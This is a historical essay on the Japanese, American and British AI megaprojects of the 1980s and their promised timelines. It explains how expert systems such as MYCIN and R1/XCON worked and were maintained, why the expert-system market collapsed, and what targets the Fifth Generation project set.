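# Government AI Megaprojects of the 1980s and Their Promised Timelines

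## Three national programmes and why they began

In the early 1980s Japan, the United States and Britain each started a large state research programme in advanced computing. The Japanese government launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, followed with the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the British government approved the Alvey programme in the same year. Planners in all three countries counted on expert systems and parallel computers to advance artificial intelligence (AI). Expert systems are programs that solve problems in a narrow field by applying rules from human experts, and parallel computers divide one job among many processors. The Japanese and American planners also specified what their machines would be able to do and by what year.

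| Programme | Sponsor | Dates | Money | Stated aim | Kind of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) | 1982–1992, with further work to 1994 | ¥54.15 billion to 1992 | Computers that reason over large stores of knowledge | Capabilities and speeds, with dates |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | DARPA | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | Machine intelligence, with military uses | Capabilities, with dates |
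| Alvey (Britain) | British government | Approval 1983, research 1984–1990 | Government and industry shared the cost | A stronger British information technology industry | Mainly industrial |

Published dates and costs vary, mostly for mundane reasons such as the years counted and the exchange rate used. Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the cost of the Japanese project at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, for 1982 to 1992. The other common total, a little under ¥57 billion, includes two more years of work, to 1994. This larger yen total usually appears as about $320 million, well below Ishikawa's dollar figure, because the exchange rates differ. Ishikawa's conversion implies 130 yen to the dollar, while the other implies about 178. Since the yen rose steeply during the project, it is safer to compare costs in yen.

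Historians can date Alvey from 1983, when the government approved it, or from 1984, when the research began. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the American programme, puts the programme's total funding at $1,000,417,775.68, which was in addition to DARPA's existing computing budget.

### Symbols, processors and generations

The planners mostly had symbolic AI in mind. In symbolic AI, programmers represent knowledge in symbols that people can read, such as words, logical statements and if-then rules, and the program derives new statements from them. A medical program might contain the rule that a certain fever and a certain blood result together suggest a certain infection, and apply it whenever a patient's record contains both. The supercomputers of the day were instead good at numerical computing, which consists of long runs of arithmetic over tables of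 numbers. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, told Congress in June 1983 that the military had little use for such machines and that his agency wanted supercomputers that could process symbols well.

Nearly every computer then in use followed a design that the mathematician John von Neumann had recommended in the 1940s. In this design, a single processor fetches data from memory, operates on it, sends the result back and begins again. Signal travel time between processor and memory was too short to matter in slow early machines, but it mattered in the Cray-1, a 1976 supercomputer with a theoretical peak of 160 million arithmetic operations per second. Engineers could shorten the distance by packing the parts closer together, but this made the machine harder to cool.

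Parallel computing offered a way round this. In a parallel machine, many processors, each with its own memory close by, work on different parts of a problem at the same time, and the machine combines their results. The University of Illinois had already designed such a machine, the ILLIAC IV, with DARPA's support, but it was extremely expensive to build and extremely hard to program.

Running symbolic AI on parallel machines raised a further difficulty, which Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, described in a draft prospectus of May 1983. Numerical problems are regular, so a programmer can divide them into pieces before the program starts and assign one piece to each processor. In a symbolic program, the rule that applies next depends on what the program has just concluded, so the machine has to divide up the work while it is running. Roland and Shiman remark that Kahn's account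 could serve as a post-mortem on what the programme later achieved and failed to achieve in parallel computing. Kahn expected research to solve the problem, and the Japanese planners made the same kind of bet.

Engineers sorted computers into generations by their components. First-generation machines ran on vacuum tubes. Transistors replaced the tubes in the second generation, from about 1959 to 1964. The third generation, of which IBM's System/360 is the usual example, ran on integrated circuits, in which many components sit on one piece of silicon. By the late 1970s manufacturers could fit an entire processor on a chip, and most people count these machines as the fourth generation. The name "fifth generation" made MITI's risky research project sound like the next step in this series. But nobody had built a fifth-generation computer, and MITI defined it largely by what it would do, which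 was to reason with knowledge, rather than by its components.

### Money, chips and Japanese industry

American AI researchers had lost funding and freedom in the 1970s. For most of the 1960s, DARPA had given a few universities generous support and asked almost nothing about how they spent it. In 1970, Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the defense budget that barred the Defense Department from conducting basic research. Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

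George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, pressed much harder, requiring every proposal to state its milestones and its measure of success. He cut speech research drastically when it missed its benchmarks. The share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60 per cent at the start of the 1970s to 42 per cent in the 1980 budget. So researchers had been promising results by set dates to get AI funding for some years before the large programmes began.

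Kahn took over the computing office in 1979 on the condition that its budget would grow. By 1982 the budget had recovered to $82 million, but he was not satisfied. He believed that chips, computer architecture and AI were ready for large advances.

The case was strongest for chips. Manufacturers were moving from 10,000 transistors on a chip towards 100,000, and nobody doubted that denser chips would make computers faster and cheaper. The case for AI relied on this progress, on the view that many early predictions about AI had failed because computers were too weak and would come true with stronger ones. Roland and Shiman cite estimates that the human brain might perform 10<sup>18</sup> arithmetic operations per second, against roughly 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> for a computer at the end of the 1970s. The gap is a factor of fifty billion, or between 35 and 36 doublings of speed. Kahn did not propose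 to close it in ten years, and he did not need to, because an expert system can be useful without matching a brain. But the estimates do suggest that the expectation of faster computers was a weak basis for predicting which human abilities a machine would have by 1990.

Competition from Japanese industry created a sense of urgency in Washington. Japanese firms had already challenged American makers of cars and consumer electronics, and had overtaken American makers of memory chips in about a decade. Kahn wrote in September 1982 that AI was "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". This was an overstatement, since the United States still led Japan in virtually every important area of computer research and development. Some observers were also reassured by the belief that Japan's advantage lay in manufacturing and not in fundamental research, but after the experience with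 memory chips, few people in Washington wanted to rely on that.

### From Tokyo to London and Washington

MITI began looking beyond American and British designs in the mid-1970s, and in 1979 it commissioned a three-year study of where computing should go next. In October 1981 it presented the resulting plan, a ten-year programme to build fifth-generation computers, at an international conference. The government set up ICOT, a dedicated institute in Tokyo, the following year.

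Britain reacted first. The Department of Industry sent a mission of academics, civil servants and business people to the October conference, partly to assess whether Britain should accept Japan's invitation to join its programme. ICL, the British computer manufacturer, was then negotiating with Fujitsu for its survival, and those talks suggested that collaboration would work only in narrow areas on which individual companies agreed. The mission concluded that Britain would do better to imitate Japan's approach than to join the programme. In 1982 a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom, drew up a British programme, which the government approved in 1983.

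The American programme became law about two years after it was first suggested. Kahn brought Cooper his idea for a major research initiative in the autumn of 1981, just as MITI was unveiling its own. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence. The two men then toured the country to sound out researchers and companies. University researchers were delighted. Michael Dertouzos, director of MIT's computer science laboratory, was already phoning company presidents to warn them about Japan.

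Cooper found the companies indifferent, but his impression is hard to accept in full. Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of Control Data Corporation, called eighteen industry leaders to a meeting in Florida. The meeting led to a private research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. Businesses were evidently willing to respond to Japan, but they were warier of government money and antitrust law.

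Kahn wrote his first proposal in September 1982, estimating a cost of $648 million to $730 million over six years. Cooper sent it back and asked for clearer military uses, and Kahn produced a second version in May 1983. That autumn, while Kahn was in hospital for an operation, Cooper had Lynn Conway and a small team rewrite it. Conway was a chip-design specialist new to the agency. DARPA issued the resulting plan on 28 October 1983, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December.

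### The book that sold the threat

Many members of Congress learned about the Japanese project from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a leading figure in expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck. Feigenbaum had examined the programme in Japan. He and McCorduck argued that the Japanese were about to take over a technology that Americans had invented, as they had in other industries, and that the United States was blind to the danger.

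Feigenbaum made the argument to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, where he called reasoning machines "the manifest destiny of computing". He named DARPA as one of the institutions that could meet the challenge and compared it with MITI. He had a stake in this, because DARPA's computing office had funded his research for years.

Many computer scientists thought he was raising a false alarm, but people in Congress were worried. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year of Strategic Computing, and Battista recommended that DARPA spend substantially more.

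Cooper and Kahn did not share the alarm. Both had visited Japan to look at the project and came home believing that the Japanese were far behind in computing and AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation, to overcome the disadvantage of their language. He used the threat anyway, and later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies." The speeches and testimony of 1983 are therefore poor evidence of how advanced the Japanese project was, though they are quite good evidence of what it took to get several hundred million dollars for AI out of Congress.

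### Ripe technology or a political opening?

Many veterans of the American programme hold that the technology itself brought it about. In their account, advances in chips and parallel design had finally made machine intelligence possible, and any competent agency would have acted. Many historians of technology look instead to circumstances outside the laboratory. In the early 1980s, Reagan was expanding the defense budget faster than any president had in peacetime, the Falklands War of 1982 had shown what "smart" weapons could do to a major power, and Congress was frightened of Japan.

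Roland and Shiman trace the programme to a combination of four things: Kahn's conviction that the three fields were ready to advance, funding under Reagan, Japan's announcement, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They consider it futile to guess what would have happened without any one of them. Their evidence deserves weight, though it has gaps. DARPA commissioned the history but later withdrew its funding, and it never gave the two historians the full access to its files that it had promised.

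The successive drafts of DARPA's plan suggest that the researchers' own agenda determined what the agency would study, while politics determined how much it could spend and when it could start. Chips, architecture and AI are at the core of all three versions, from September 1982 to October 1983, but the rationale changed. It was Japan in the first draft and the Soviet Union in the second, and Cooper then went back to Japan when he talked to members of Congress. Kahn had also wanted more money since 1979, two years before the Tokyo conference.

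An advisory panel to the Defense Department reviewed the programme's military uses and reported in December 1984, after work had begun. Two of its members dissented: Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360, and Robert Everett, president of the defense research company Mitre. Both doubted that AI was as advanced as DARPA supposed. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers, and Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready for them. Neither man opposed computing research, and Brooks recommended small, powerful microcomputers as the better investment. Their doubts were about AI, the part of the plan where progress was hardest to measure and on which the promised military machines depended.

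Politics also shaped the form of the promises. Congressional contacts had told Cooper that he would need a clear, hard-hitting proposal to win that much money, so he asked Kahn to specify military products, milestones and dates. Kahn resisted. He often said that asking researchers to name their results in advance was like asking Lewis and Clark to describe the American West before they set out. He eventually gave way and supplied the dates, on condition that the plan carry no author's name.

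## How expert systems worked, and their commercial rise and collapse

In 1983, expert systems looked like the part of AI most ready for use. An expert system stores rules and facts in a knowledge base, and a separate inference engine chooses which rule to apply. A working memory holds what the program has established so far about the current case. Because the rules are separate from the inference engine, a programmer can, at least in principle, add a rule without rewriting the rest. Planners could therefore think of progress in AI as writing more rules and building machines that ran them faster.

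### The rule cycle

The inference engine works in a loop, which *The Formative Years* (John McDermott, 1981) describes for OPS, a rule language that grew out of DARPA-funded research. On each cycle, the engine compares the conditions of every rule with the contents of working memory and finds the rules whose conditions all hold. It fires one of them, which changes working memory, so different rules may match on the next cycle. When several rules match, OPS favours the one that uses more of the available facts, on the assumption that a more specific rule suits the case better.

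Suppose a doctor uses a small expert system to find out whether the bacterium *Pseudomonas* is causing a patient's infection. The program and its numbers are invented, and the medicine is simplified.

| Rule | If | Then | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The white-cell count is very low | The patient's defences are weak | 0.9 |
| 2 | The bacterium is rod-shaped and the patient's defences are weak | It is *Pseudomonas* | 0.75 |
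| 3 | The bacterium is rod-shaped and the patient has serious burns | It is *Pseudomonas* | 0.5 |
| 4 | The culture shows no blue-green pigment | It is *Pseudomonas* | −0.4 |
| 5 | *Pseudomonas* has a certainty above 0.2 | Recommend a drug that kills it | none |

The last column follows MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. In the mid-1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised certainty factors for it, which run from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). Adams explains in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* that the numbers in MYCIN's rules were expert physicians' estimates of how strongly a piece of evidence tends to prove or disprove a hypothesis.

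The doctor enters four facts. The low white-cell count, the burns and the missing pigment each get a certainty of 1. The rod shape gets only 0.8, because the slide was hard to read. The program then runs as follows:

1. Rules 1, 3 and 4 match. Rule 2 does not, because working memory holds nothing yet about the patient's defences. The engine fires rule 1 and records weak defences with a certainty of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9.
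2. Rule 2 now matches, and the engine fires it. Where a rule has two conditions, the engine takes the less certain one, here 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor. *Pseudomonas* gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
3. The engine fires rule 3, which contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. It does not simply add this to the 0.6. The new evidence closes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to certainty, so the total becomes 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. Supporting evidence can never push the total past 1.
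4. The engine fires rule 4, which counts against *Pseudomonas* at −0.4. MYCIN's original method was to subtract, which gives 0.36. A later version divides the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two amounts, which gives 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6.
5. Only rule 5 is left. The certainty is above 0.2 by either method, so the program recommends the drug.

Rule 5 matched as soon as rule 2 fired, so the engine also needs a policy that delays the choice of treatment until it has considered the evidence. The program records the rules it fires, so if the doctor asks how it chose the drug, it can print rule 5, then the three rules that bore on *Pseudomonas*, and then the facts behind them. MYCIN itself searched in the opposite direction. It started with the question of which organism was present, looked for rules whose conclusions could help answer it, and prompted the doctor for any missing facts.

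The program treats rules 2 and 3 as separate pieces of evidence, but serious burns themselves weaken a patient's defences. The two rules partly count the same thing twice, so 0.76 is too high. This mistake is easy to spot among five rules but much harder to find among thousands, where one rule's conclusion becomes evidence for another.

Many AI researchers of the 1970s accepted this looseness because they thought full probability theory was impractical, as Heckerman recalls in *The Certainty Factor Model*. Certainty factors became the standard method for handling uncertainty in rule-based systems. Shortliffe, who had invented them, later changed his view. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he wrote with Heckerman, describes their theoretical and practical limits and argues that belief networks, which are firmly based on probability theory, overcome many of them.

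### Two successes

MYCIN did well in a test that Victor Yu and colleagues reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. Eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing which came from the program. They rated 65 per cent of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five specialists on Stanford's faculty.

This was a real but narrow achievement. Eight judges rated ten cases, so each score rests on 80 ratings, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings. The result supports the claim that a program could match specialists on one disease, but it is not evidence about medicine in general. MYCIN never entered routine hospital use.

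The commercial success was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose the parts of its VAX computers from a list of about 400, and a typical system contained around 90 of them. Somebody had to check each order, add whatever was missing and work out where everything went. Digital had tried and failed several times to automate this work with ordinary programs.

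One of R1's rules dealt with the circuit boards that connect terminals. If the program was placing boards, had chosen a board of this type, had not yet given it panel space and had found a suitable position with enough free slots, it then checked the panel space. Configuring an order took about a thousand such steps, with an average of three possible ways forward at each. R1 rarely had to search among them, because its rules contained enough knowledge to choose correctly at each step.

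The first version of R1, in April 1979, had 250 rules and took three person-months to build. McDermott guessed that it contained half the knowledge R1 needed, and suggested that an adequate version would take four or five months. The suggestion "somehow became a commitment" to configure at least 75 per cent of orders correctly by the end of September. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then R1 had tripled in size, rather than doubled as his guess had implied.

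Digital then had six experts check R1's work on 50 recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and nearly all at a finer level of detail than Digital's own staff used. The company put R1 into regular use in January 1980 and later called it XCON.

By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders, and estimates of what it was saving Digital around then range from $25 million to $40 million a year. The exact figure is hard to trust because only Digital could measure it, and much of the saving came from avoiding costs, such as free parts for customers whose orders had gone wrong. It is much easier to believe that the program was worth having, since Digital kept paying people to maintain it.

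Results like these made building larger systems seem like a matter of engineering. In 1982, the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) judged that expert systems were becoming cost-effective and starting to enter commercial use. DARPA went further in its October 1983 plan, writing that the technology could already mechanise the knowledge and reasoning of human experts "in many fields". According to Roland and Shiman, expert systems at the time had about 2,000 rules, while DARPA wanted systems with 30,000.

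### Getting knowledge out of experts

Knowledge acquisition, the work of turning an expert's knowledge into rules, was slow because experts could not simply write down what they knew, and faster computers did not change that. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests, had only 55 rules, but no textbook contained them, and engineers had to get them from one physiologist in long sessions.

At Digital, McDermott would run R1 on some orders and show the results to the experts. When an expert objected, the two of them would work out what kind of situation R1 had handled wrongly and what it should have done. Each conversation produced several new rules. For two parts of the job, the experts insisted that they had already told him everything relevant, so he wrote those parts as ordinary program code. The experts were mistaken, and his team later had to replace the code with rules.

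Most of the effort went into special cases. R1 could configure simple orders with its first 250 rules, but needed 500 more to handle unusual ones. Digital also had no single source for the eight to ten pieces of information that R1 needed about each component, and compiling them for 420 components took another three person-months.

Errors also came to light slowly. In the formal test, a panel of six experts took about 58 hours to check 50 orders and found 12 mistakes. The first order took eight hours, the second took two, and the rest took about one each. Digital expected R1 to configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly soon afterwards, but from May to December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders.

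The problem reports fell fairly evenly into five classes. R1 was at fault in three of them, which were wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules. The other two were bad input and confusion on the part of the person reporting. This suggests that R1 was at fault in roughly a quarter of all orders, about the same rate as its 12 mistakes in 50 test orders. Months of corrections had therefore not visibly reduced the share of orders that R1 got wrong, probably because the factories kept sending it kinds of order that it had not handled before.

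R1 also began with a favourable problem. Digital's older PDP-11 line had more than ten times as many components as the VAX and vaguer rules for combining them, and the company had nearly asked for a PDP-11 program first. McDermott thought that if it had, Digital would probably never have adopted R1. He called the VAX task "a perfect size" and said that it did not push the available techniques very hard. That made it a good choice for a first project, but R1's success was a poor basis for predicting how later projects would go.

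### The upkeep of XCON

The number of rules in XCON gives some idea of how the work grew. The figures up to 1980 come from McDermott, and the last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987).

| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | First version |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special cases |
| June 1980 | 500 | A complete rewrite |
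| December 1980 | 850 | New duties and corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Seven years of growth |

Four people spent a total of about four person-months on the rewrite. They removed rules that duplicated one another or turned out to be unnecessary. McDermott was surprised by how much had accumulated in little more than a year. He concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted set of rules, and he expected R1 to need rewriting again.

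Most of the growth in R1's rules in the second half of 1980 came from changes in its job. Only about 100 of the 350 new rules filled gaps that problem reports had exposed. Another 50 dealt with incomplete orders. McDermott had designed R1 to add missing parts automatically, but then learned that the factories preferred to assemble what the customer had ordered while someone phoned to ask about the rest. About 100 rules handled customers with special requirements, and the last 100 planned the layout of the machine room. Digital had set up a group of 12 people to maintain the program, and its new programmers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language.

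In 1981 McDermott reported that adding new abilities to XCON had required almost no change to its existing rules. Six years later Soloway and colleagues found that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting steadily harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language, RIME, to make it easier to maintain.

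The difficulty comes from the rule cycle, in which any rule may fire whenever its conditions hold. A new rule can therefore fire before an old one and change the facts the old one depended on. A programmer adding a rule has to consider which others might match in the same situation, and there are more of these every year. At XCON's rate of change, a system of 30,000 rules would need 15,000 rule changes a year. This comparison is pessimistic for fields that are more stable than a computer maker's catalogue, but it is not clear that battlefields are.

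### Outside the rules

Expert systems also failed abruptly at the edge of their field, a fault researchers called brittleness. The five-rule program above would recommend its drug just as firmly for a patient with a dangerous allergy to it, because none of its rules covers allergies. A doctor who is unsure can use general knowledge of how bodies work, but the program has no such knowledge and cannot detect when a case is outside its field.

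Researchers knew how to build programs that reasoned from first principles. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) called these "high-road" systems and judged them too slow for large practical problems, because each step of reasoning accomplished so little. Commercial builders took a middle road, using rules from experts and ready-made tactics for applying them. These systems focused on a single task and often contained no statement of where their knowledge ended. They were both fast and brittle because their rules recorded the expert's conclusions and left out most of the understanding behind them.

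R1 had a harmless gap of this kind. Its early version laid out every cabinet in a straight line without allowing for the size of the customer's room, so it could not work out the exact length of some cables. Because the programmers knew what was missing, they could fix it with 100 more rules and about three months' work. In war or medicine, people often find out what an expert system is missing when the gap can do harm.

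### The companies

Businesses were far more interested in the successes of expert systems than in maintaining them. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites typical estimates that about $1 billion was invested in expert systems in 1985 alone. IBM, General Electric, General Motors and other large firms built systems for their own use. The start-ups Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference Corporation and Carnegie Group dominated the market for tools and consulting.

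Feigenbaum, whose warnings about Japan had reached Congress in 1983, was involved in two of the four companies. IntelliCorp began in 1980 as IntelliGenetics, which sold biologists access to a gene-cloning program on shared computers. He held stock and sat on the board. By 1983 sales were sluggish, and he suggested turning to a product based on EMYCIN, which was MYCIN with the medical knowledge removed. This kind of empty expert system was called a shell, and customers were supposed to add their own rules. The company's shell, KEE, came out in late 1983, just as the company was running out of money.

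Feigenbaum and a group of colleagues, nearly all from Stanford, started Teknowledge by putting in a few thousand dollars each. The company earned most of its income from consulting. It also sold a shell for the IBM personal computer for $12,000. Roland and Shiman note that the founders had great expertise in AI and very little in business. In 1984 DARPA nevertheless chose Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to build general-purpose tools for Strategic Computing, with initial contracts of about $1.8 million and $1.3 million respectively.

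Other companies sold the hardware. Most AI programmers worked in a language called Lisp, and Symbolics, Lisp Machine Incorporated, Texas Instruments and Xerox built workstations to run it. Much of the appeal of these Lisp machines came from their excellent programming tools. But the makers produced them in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories, so the market depended on a small community keeping its funding.

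### The "Dark Ages" panel

Some researchers foresaw trouble while the boom was still growing. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, in Austin, Drew McDermott of Yale (not R1's author) opened a panel on whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. He sketched a worst case for the next five years in which DARPA's "autonomous vehicles fail to roll", the Fifth Generation project goes nowhere, every start-up fails and nobody can get money for AI. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it likely.

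Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had little training in the subject. He predicted that these groups would produce less than the companies expected, that the companies' presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department, and that research funding would then suffer. Ten years earlier, his colleague Eugene Charniak had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do the things he had promised within ten years. He told the audience that the ten years had passed and he had not done them.

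B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University attacked the idea that researchers could simply make existing systems bigger. He caricatured it as "Let's run 30,000 rules", and DARPA's plan had the same number. He thought the field had weak theories of knowledge and even weaker theories of how to use it, and that faster machines would not fix either. He expected an "AI dusk", which would be milder than a winter.

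Marvin Minsky of MIT was not on the panel, and the transcript contains no remarks attributed to him. The journalist Mitchell Waldrop mentions him only as a fellow guest at a seminar in New York state earlier that week. *ai winter* (2021), however, repeats a popular version of this event in which Schank and Minsky warned the business world together.

John McDermott, R1's author, agreed that many customers had wrong ideas about AI, but he doubted that disappointed customers would walk away. He thought that if they got something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, they would learn what the technology could do and carry on. The business people he met tended to be more cautious than he was.

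His own history with Digital helps explain his confidence. Digital's managers had been sceptical from the start, and in 1981 he said R1 had survived partly because it seldom did less than people expected. His experience is good evidence about a customer with low expectations, but by 1984 the start-ups and DARPA were raising money on high expectations.

When an audience member asked for successful systems other than R1, McDermott named several, including the Drilling Advisor, but said he did not know how the companies were using most of them or what they saved. He was better placed than almost anyone to know, so the boom evidently rested on very few systems whose results an outsider could check.

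Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI programmes, also spoke. He was optimistic about government funding, but he correctly expected a shake-out soon among both the machine makers and the expert-system companies.

### The fall from 1987

Accounts usually date the collapse from 1987, and the Lisp machine makers suffered first. Lisp Machine Incorporated went bankrupt that year. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had far more customers, so their makers could improve them faster and sell them for much less. Once these workstations ran AI software well enough, few buyers had a reason to pay extra for special hardware.

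The software firms had a different problem. Senator argues that shells were never a viable business, because the main cost of an expert system was acquiring the knowledge, and a shell came without any. Customers wanted a finished system for their own industry. Some such systems existed. The software-history post *AI memories* recalls a well-known success in credit decisions at American Express and fairly vigorous use by airlines, but judges that the vendors as a group did not accomplish much.

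Even an expert system that worked might save little. Diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's day, as Senator points out, so automating it would not have made doctors much more productive. In large companies, the essential technology was usually the database, and an expert system running on a separate machine was awkward to connect to it.

"Collapse" describes the market better than the firms or the technique. The four leading start-ups all survived the 1980s. Other companies bought Carnegie Group in 1998 and Inference Corporation in 1999. Teknowledge closed sometime between 2007 and 2010, and IntelliCorp, which had moved KEE to ordinary personal computers, sold its assets in 2019.

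Working systems also continued to appear. Senator counted titles at an annual conference that accepted only AI applications already in use. "Expert" or "knowledge" appeared in up to 12 of 30 titles in 1989, up to 11 of 16 in 1993 and no more than 4 of 17 in 1995. Over the same years, "expert system" disappeared from the titles at the main research conference. By then the makers of Oracle and other database systems had begun to include rule processing as a standard feature.

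## What Japan's Fifth Generation project promised

In October 1981, less than two years after Digital put R1 into regular use, a Japanese committee proposed a new generation of computers that would reason with facts and rules. Its report to the Tokyo conference listed translation and conversation among the tasks these computers would perform for users. ICOT, which started work in April 1982, followed a narrower programme that concentrated on machines for logical inference and the software to run on them. The verdict on the project depends heavily on which plan a historian judges it against, because ICOT could build a fast parallel machine without building the translator the committee had proposed.

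### From national needs to targets

The Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry, formed the committee in 1979. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. The members came from universities, government laboratories, computer makers and a bank, and a division of MITI organised their work. Their findings became the conference's keynote speech, and Moto-oka edited the proceedings, *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*.

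The committee began with what it thought Japan would need in the 1990s. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) lists four needs: higher productivity in farming, fishing, offices and services, a way for a country short of land and fuel to compete, energy savings, and support for an ageing population. The committee then looked at technologies that seemed ready, such as denser chips and AI research, and thought it "quite natural to hope" for a great leap in computing in about ten years. Starting from national needs was a reasonable way to choose goals but a poor way to set dates for them, because Japan's need for a technology such as machine translation did not make it easier to develop.

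The committee acknowledged that machine translation had once looked easy but had then stalled, and that language programs still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It said AI had not become practical because researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, preparing the data and programs took a lot of labour, and computers designed for arithmetic ran AI programs too slowly. It considered slow computers the most harmful problem, so it wanted a machine designed for AI early in the project.

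Much of the plan depended on the assumption that slow computers were a bigger obstacle than the labour of gathering knowledge. If so, a machine thousands of times faster might bring translation and conversation within reach. But there was already reason to think the labour was the bigger obstacle, since most of the work on the expert system R1 went into extracting and correcting knowledge.

In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), Brian Gaines offered a commercial explanation for the project's goals. Manufacturers were already making about 25 chips a year for every person in the world, and he argued that only consumers could absorb future output. Consumers would buy enough computers only if anyone could use them, which in his view explained the interest in speech, pictures and everyday language. However, this is his reconstruction, and the needs the committee listed mostly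 concern industry and public services.

### What the computers were to do

JIPDEC divided the work into 26 research themes, with 1990 as the target year for complete prototypes. The themes closest to the user had numerical targets, usually with an interim target.

| Application | Interim target | Final target |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | None listed | 100,000 words; 90 per cent accuracy, with people editing the rest; at most 30 per cent of the cost of human translation |
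| Question answering | 2,000 words and 1,000 rules in five years | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules, in several professional fields |
| Typewriter that takes dictation | Several hundred to several thousand words | About 10,000 words, with automatic correction of errors |
| Spoken replies to questions | Several thousand words | About 10,000 words, in natural conversation |
| Identifying a speaker by voice | 50 to 60 people | Several hundred people |
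| Storing and finding images | About 10,000 images, at half the final speed | About 100,000 images; storage in a few seconds and retrieval in a tenth of a second |
| Playing the board game Go | Amateur subgrade 10 | Amateur grade 1 |

It is unclear what the 90 per cent in the translation target refers to. If it means that nine sentences in ten are correct, an editor has two sentences to fix on a page of twenty. If it means nine words in ten, and the errors fall at random, only about one twenty-word sentence in eight has no errors. In either case the editor has to check the whole page to find the mistakes, which makes the cost target harder to meet.

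Most of the other targets measure size. The speech targets set no error rate, so a typewriter with a 10,000-word vocabulary could arguably have met the target while getting a third of the words wrong. DARPA had been stricter in 1971, when it asked for a speech system with a 1,000-word vocabulary, a limited subject and an error rate below 10 per cent.

Gaines called the targets for question answering and speech "not very demanding", and thought the translation target was within reach for technical text. The results he cited make his view of the speech target hard to accept. IBM had recognised between 67 and 99 per cent of connected speech from a single speaker with a 1,000-word vocabulary, and a Japanese team had reached 93 per cent for ten speakers with about 2,000 words. The committee wanted five to ten times as many words. In a separate theme on the interface between people and machines,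 it also required the computer to understand unspecified speakers in almost real time.

For question answering, Gaines compared the target of 10,000 rules with the roughly 2,500 in XCON. XCON's upkeep later showed that keeping four times as many rules correct would have been harder than storing them.

### Logical inferences per second

To support these applications, the committee wanted a machine that could run at 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). One inference is one step of a syllogism. For example, a computer takes one step to conclude that Tanaka delivers by rail if it is given that Tanaka is a supplier in Osaka and that every supplier in Osaka delivers by rail. JIPDEC estimated that existing computers needed 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions per inference and ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS.

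The target was 1,000 to 10,000 times as fast as a good workstation, which ran at about 100,000 LIPS, and up to 100,000 times as fast as the slowest machines in JIPDEC's range.

Most of the gain had to come from parallelism. The committee's largest planned machine had 1,000 to 10,000 processors and used data flow, a design in which each instruction runs as soon as its data arrive. If every processor ran at 100,000 LIPS and never waited for another, together they would reach the target of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. The committee may not have calculated the target this way, but the match suggests that the processors would have to run with almost no waiting unless they also got faster.

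In the same report, the committee planned a separate machine for arithmetic with 1,000 processors, each performing 4 million operations per second. It allowed for lost capacity by expecting only about 1 billion operations per second overall, a quarter of the processors' combined speed. The same loss in symbolic work would have required processors four times as fast as they would need to be with no loss. Better chips might have reached that speed by 1990, but Kahn pointed out at DARPA in 1983 that symbolic programs are harder to divide among processors than arithmetic.

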